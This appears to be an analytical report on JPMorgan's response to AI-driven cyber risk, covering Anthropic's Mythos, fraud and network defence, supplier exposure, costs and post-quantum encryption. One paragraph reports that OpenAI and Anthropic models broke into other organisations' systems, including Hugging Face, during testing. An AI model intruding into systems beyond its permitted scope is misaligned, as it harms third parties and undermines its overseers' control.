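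Safety is also an argument for wider access. The New York Fed found in simulations that an attack on a group of small banks could impair one of the largest, so leaving small banks exposed endangers JPMorgan too. But every extra user is another place from which the model could leak or be misused. Small banks buy much of their software from outside suppliers, so giving those suppliers access might protect many banks without giving the model to each of them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, and Japan's largest banks have also received the model.

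Dimon is less keen on other kinds of regulation. In May Sorkin asked about a possible executive order requiring approval of new AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Amodei called the agency "a cautionary tale" because it slows medical progress. Dimon said the government could help by not overburdening banks "when we have eight regulators asking us the same damn questions". The June order shut down two models worldwide over a technique that researchers had reported. Dimon had warned against overreaction in his April letter and usually complains of heavy-handed government, but he did not treat the order as an overreaction.

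### Too much alarm or too little?

Some security specialists think Mythos's reputation is inflated. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the "common wisdom" that it finds vulnerabilities better than other models. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's published figures after five months and found that they did not reconcile. It also noted that Anthropic had published only a small fraction of its findings. VulnCheck does not dispute that AI is very useful for finding flaws.

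These criticisms weaken the case that Mythos is unique, and they are a good reason not to repeat Anthropic's totals as settled fact. They weaken Dimon's warning less. AISI measured an improvement without relying on Anthropic's counts, and if other models are as good as Mythos, restricting Mythos protects banks less than he suggests.

Lichtenberg has the opposite complaint, that Dimon and Amodei sidestepped Sorkin's question and projected calm while disclosing alarming facts. He called tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, most of them unrepaired, "pretty much the definition of a freakout-worthy situation". This is a little unfair to Dimon, who had said "very high risk" at the same event. But Dimon did move quickly from the danger to how well the financial sector was preparing, and his tone was more reassuring than his own estimate that repairs would take a year or so.

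By October the argument had widened from software flaws to the models' own behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei had called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had joined him. Dimon told Bloomberg that agents and Mythos could cause real trouble that was worth worrying about, but that he was "not going to get hysterical" over whether the risk was existential. He said JPMorgan was "rolling up our sleeves" to fix the problem.

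Patching is a sensible priority for a bank with software to repair. It is a weaker answer to people who fear losing control of AI, including several who build it. Patching makes a bank harder for an uncontrolled model to break into, but it does not help developers control the model.

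## How does JPMorgan use AI in its defence, and what does that cost?

JPMorgan uses AI to screen payments and logins for fraud, watch its networks for intruders, and find flaws in its own software. It publishes a fair amount about fraud but very little about the other two uses. This secrecy is understandable, since attackers would benefit from knowing what the bank can detect, but it means outsiders cannot verify most of the results.

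### Screening payments and logins

A fraud model compares the details of a payment, such as the amount, the recipient, the device and the customer's past habits, with patterns from earlier payments known to be genuine or fraudulent. It then produces a risk score. The bank lets low-risk payments through. It can block a high-risk one, ask the customer to confirm it, or pass it to an investigator. Banks used these models long before chatbots existed. In February 2026 JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told investors that machine learning had been improving fraud detection for many years, according to JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026).

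False alarms are a large part of the difficulty in detecting fraud. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90 percent of the frauds but also flags 1 percent of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it will catch 90 frauds and raise 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99 percent of its alerts will be wrong. In 2023 JPMorgan's payments business said AI screening had cut rejections at the account validation stage by 15 to 20 percent. Holding up fewer payments is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how much fraud the bank stops.

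JPMorgan's most specific claim about fraud itself comes from Marianne Lake, who runs its consumer bank. In *2025 Annual Report*, Lake (2026) reports that the rate of fraud and scam claims fell 21 percent in a year across payment methods. She credits "ongoing efforts", including better models for spotting suspicious logins, blocking riskier Zelle payments that originate on social media, asking customers to verify risky transactions in the Chase app, and passkeys, which let customers log in without a password that a criminal could steal. Several of these measures need no AI, and Lake does not estimate how much each one contributed.

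According to a footnote, the 21 percent calculation also includes transfers between accounts inside the bank only from September 2024, and one type of electronic bank payment only from April 2024. The earlier year therefore seems to leave out some payments that the later year counts. If those payments are safer than average, including them lowers the claim rate even if fraud stays the same. For example, 100 claims on a million payments is a rate of one in 10,000. If the bank then counts another 250,000 internal transfers that nobody disputes, the rate falls by 20 percent. The bank may have adjusted for this, and much of the improvement may be real, but the published figure isn't enough to tell.

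Other claims are vaguer. Lake writes that the value her division gets from AI and machine learning rose nearly 60 percent in a year, but this covers every use of the technology and she does not define "value". In JPMorganChase's *Future-Ready by Design*, Jennifer Piepszak, the chief operating officer, claims "measurable value" in fraud and other areas but gives no measurements. The Asian Banker reports about 400 AI projects in the commercial and investment bank, including fraud detection and money-laundering checks, but the number of projects does not show how well they work.

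### Watching the network

In January 2024 Mary Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business, said in Davos that people tried to hack the bank 45 billion times a day. The bank soon corrected this. The number covered all activity its monitoring systems collected, malicious or not, including employees' logins and automated scans.

No team of people could read 45 billion records a day, so monitoring software typically learns what is normal for each user and machine and flags departures, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files at night. This can catch an intruder using a stolen login, which a scan for known malware would miss. An analyst decides whether there is an innocent explanation. If there isn't, the security team can disconnect the machine and cancel the credentials.

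JPMorgan reports no result for this work comparable to Lake's 21 percent. Piepszak writes only that the bank protects its systems with "physical, electronic and procedural safeguards". The average time an intruder goes unnoticed would be a more informative measure, though a bank might reasonably keep it secret.

The bank also has more to watch because it recently gave employees an AI agent that can take action across the company. Piepszak acknowledges that security must keep up as such agents evolve. This is already a practical problem, since the Binance thieves used an internal AI tool.

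### Testing Mythos on the bank's own code

Pat Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, said in Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing that the programme let the bank evaluate new defensive tools "on our own terms". He promised a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding what to do next, committing the bank to test Mythos without endorsing it.

A bank searching for flaws gives the model its source code and perhaps a working copy of the program. The model points to a suspected vulnerability and may write a test that triggers it. Engineers then have to confirm the flaw and repair it. JPMorgan has plenty of old code to examine. Barnum told investors in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, that the bank was shifting its modernisation work from infrastructure to application code and data.

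On the April earnings call, Barnum said new models would bring both opportunities and risks for cyber security, according to Constellation Research. He said the bank had long paid attention to security, though AI had made the threat more prominent. Dimon pointed to money, expert staff and constant contact with the government, as well as to the new tool, Mythos. Ordinary precautions still matter because Mythos will not find every flaw. If the bank limits what each account can reach and keeps good backups, an attacker who exploits a flaw it missed can do less damage.

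Neither Barnum nor Dimon said on the call how many flaws Mythos had found in JPMorgan's code, or how many the bank had fixed. Dimon's later estimate that repairs would take "a year or so" suggests Mythos found quite a few. The bank still has access to the technology. Anthropic (2026) has since divided its security programme into three tiers and is moving existing Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access, which includes the newer Mythos 5.1.

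### Suppliers and smaller banks

JPMorgan can patch the programs it writes, but it usually has to wait for suppliers to patch the ones it buys. Suppliers may also hold the bank's data or have a direct connection to its systems, so an attacker who gets into a supplier may not need to attack the bank itself. In an open letter to suppliers in April 2025, Opet wrote that security incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced JPMorgan to act quickly, and in some cases to isolate a compromised provider. That November, hackers stole data from SitusAMC, which processes property loans for many large lenders, and press reports named JPMorgan among the clients whose data might be affected.

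Smaller banks create a similar problem. They exchange payments with JPMorgan, and in the New York Fed's simulations an attack on enough of them left a very large bank short of cash. Many also buy software from the same suppliers. But they have less money to look for flaws. In National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances*, Nate Porter of the consultancy West Monroe said the largest institutions can experiment with AI on a scale that a mid-sized bank may be unable to fund.

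Anthropic's confidentiality terms initially restricted sharing of what Mythos found. The company later relaxed them, so JPMorgan can now formally warn community and regional banks about vulnerabilities, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation "from warning others". A warning helps a small bank switch off a dangerous feature or watch it more closely, but the bank may still have to wait for its supplier to write the patch. Many of the partners Anthropic added in June maintain software that many other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

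The press reported in August 2026 that Dimon was assembling an alliance of companies to deal with AI risk. This fits his call in May for the big banks to patch shared software together. Bank chief executives already discuss cyber security through the Financial Services Forum, which met in Washington in April to talk about AI. A new alliance would probably add most if it included software suppliers, since banks cannot repair a supplier's product themselves.

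### What JPMorgan spends

JPMorgan expects to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, 10 percent more than in 2025. This is a general technology budget rather than a security budget, covering everything from cloud computing to the systems for taking over the Apple Card. Barnum attributed the increase to inflation, heavier use of the bank's systems, and higher memory chip prices caused by AI-related shortages. The bank is also spending about $1.2 billion more on major projects, but has found about $600 million in efficiencies, some of them from AI.

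The AI budget is much smaller. Dimon said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and saved about as much. That sum also pays for uses such as marketing and customer service, so it is not a security figure either.

In the passage on cyber risk in his April 2026 shareholder letter, Dimon says only that the bank invests "significantly" in security. In April 2019 he put the figure at nearly $600 million a year, which would be about 3 percent of the 2026 technology budget. The bank probably spends more now, but the letter does not show how much more, or how much of any increase is due to AI. Dimon also complains in the letter that the capital rules for operational risk give banks no credit for measures that reduce that risk. If he is right, better security may save JPMorgan money by preventing losses, but it does not lower the capital the bank must hold.

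### The outage and the "arsonists"

On Monday 16 November 2026, thousands of customers had trouble reaching their accounts at several large American banks or sending money through Zelle. The trouble began at JPMorgan, whose spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said that the problem was "not cyber-related" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The bank also said that customers still had access to their accounts and funds (Dina, 2026, *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*). *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that the bank had restored normal transaction processing by the next day.

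Evangelisti called the fault "not a systemic issue" because other banks' transactions were slow only when JPMorgan was on the other side. That is a fair description of a short fault, but the New York Fed's simulations of a wider crisis also begin with trouble at one large bank. He did not explain what introduced the bug. A hurried patch can cause such a failure, but nothing in the bank's account suggests that one did here.

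A few days later, at an event, Dimon reportedly compared using frontier models for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". According to *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"* (Tiarsmith, 2026), the Financial Times published the remark on 6 December, citing people familiar with the matter. Although the remark came soon after the outage, the bank's explanation gives no reason to blame AI companies for it.

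Executives at two other large banks told the Financial Times anonymously that they shared Dimon's resentment. One chief executive said their bank had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except defending against weaknesses that the frontier labs had exposed, according to 董 (2026), in *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头*, a Chinese account of the report. This supports the complaint better than the metaphor of arsonists selling fire extinguishers does, because banks can shop around for a model that summarises documents but feel they must pay for the best one when attackers might have it too.

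Calling the AI companies "arsonists" is unfair in one respect, since Mythos mostly exposed existing flaws. But the companies build models that make old flaws easier to exploit, then charge for help fixing them. A bank that had an obscure flaw for 20 years without harm might well feel that it was having to pay because of somebody else's invention.

Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including delaying the release of Mythos to allow more work on defences. The delay helped JPMorgan, which already had the model. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits when it launched Project Glasswing. But Amodei was answering a charge of recklessness, not the bankers' complaint about cost. Even if Anthropic gave up revenue in the spring, it could still profit from the banks' worries in the winter.

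Banks are unlikely to escape this dependence. According to Pringle (2026) in *Jamie Dimon says using AI for protection is like ‘buying a fire extinguisher’*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expects AI to take over the monitoring of cyber attacks and argues that switching it off would then switch off the defences too.

### The cost of new encryption

On 5 December, the day before the Financial Times report, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ordinary patching may not fix these weaknesses. Banks use cryptography to keep payment instructions secret and to prove who sent them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were not affected.

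Regulators had already asked banks to move to such "post-quantum" encryption by 2035, and by 2031 for the most important systems, because they worried that quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption. Katharine Braddick, head of the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, told lawmakers that the danger now seemed to "be a risk arising from frontier AI". America's National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

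Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to banks, estimates that the world's banks would spend about $25 billion replacing their old encryption if they rushed, and about $12 billion if they did it in an orderly way. A bank has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, including cash machines, websites, and links to suppliers and other banks, and replace it without cutting off anyone who has not yet changed. Rushing costs more because the bank has to scrap working equipment and compete with every other bank for the same specialists, whereas with years to prepare it can do much of the work when equipment is due for replacement anyway.

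Most banks are not ready for quantum computing. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority gave its banks an average of 2.3 out of 10 for quantum preparedness this year, and half had no formal plan. In the European Union, only 8 percent of banks had a roadmap, according to the European Banking Authority.

Even the higher estimate, for rushed upgrades, is not enormous for the whole industry, since JPMorgan alone will spend nearly $20 billion on technology this year. If JPMorgan had to pay a tenth of that estimate, which is probably too large a share, it would spend $2.5 billion, or about 13 percent of its technology budget. But that would be more than four times the $600 million in efficiencies that Barnum expects in 2026, only part of which comes from AI. An executive at a large American bank told the Financial Times that the upgrades would probably cost more than the productivity savings the bank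 had promised from AI. That is believable on these numbers, at least for a year or two. Tiarsmith reports that Barnum has said the benefits of AI are not observable in JPMorgan's current earnings.

Several headlines put the $25 billion next to Dimon's remark about arsonists. He made the remark in November, before the public announcement about cryptography, so it is not good evidence of what he thinks of this cost.

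### The bank's own interests

JPMorgan is Anthropic's customer as well as its partner in Project Glasswing. The bank's internal AI platform, LLM Suite, has used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dimon shared a stage with Amodei in May at the launch of AI agents that Anthropic had developed with banks, asset managers and insurers. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's announcements as "perhaps the most aggressive push yet" by an AI company into financial services. Dimon's presence probably helped Anthropic sell its products, and his complaint six months later was partly a customer's objection to the price.

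The bank can also make money from other companies' fear of cyber attacks. Its Special Advisory Services connect important clients with its in-house experts, including those in cyber security. Dimon's April 2026 letter says the bank intends to extend the service to more companies that have a long-term relationship with it and use it as a lead bank, so the service is partly a way of keeping valuable clients. JPMorgan's $1.5 trillion plan to finance industries important to national security also covers cyber security companies, and the bank will initially invest up to $10 billion of its own money across the plan.

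These interests are a reason to look for outside evidence when Dimon describes the threat or praises the bank's defences. They do not explain why he began warning about the threat, since he was already doing so in his April 2019 letter, two years before Anthropic was founded.
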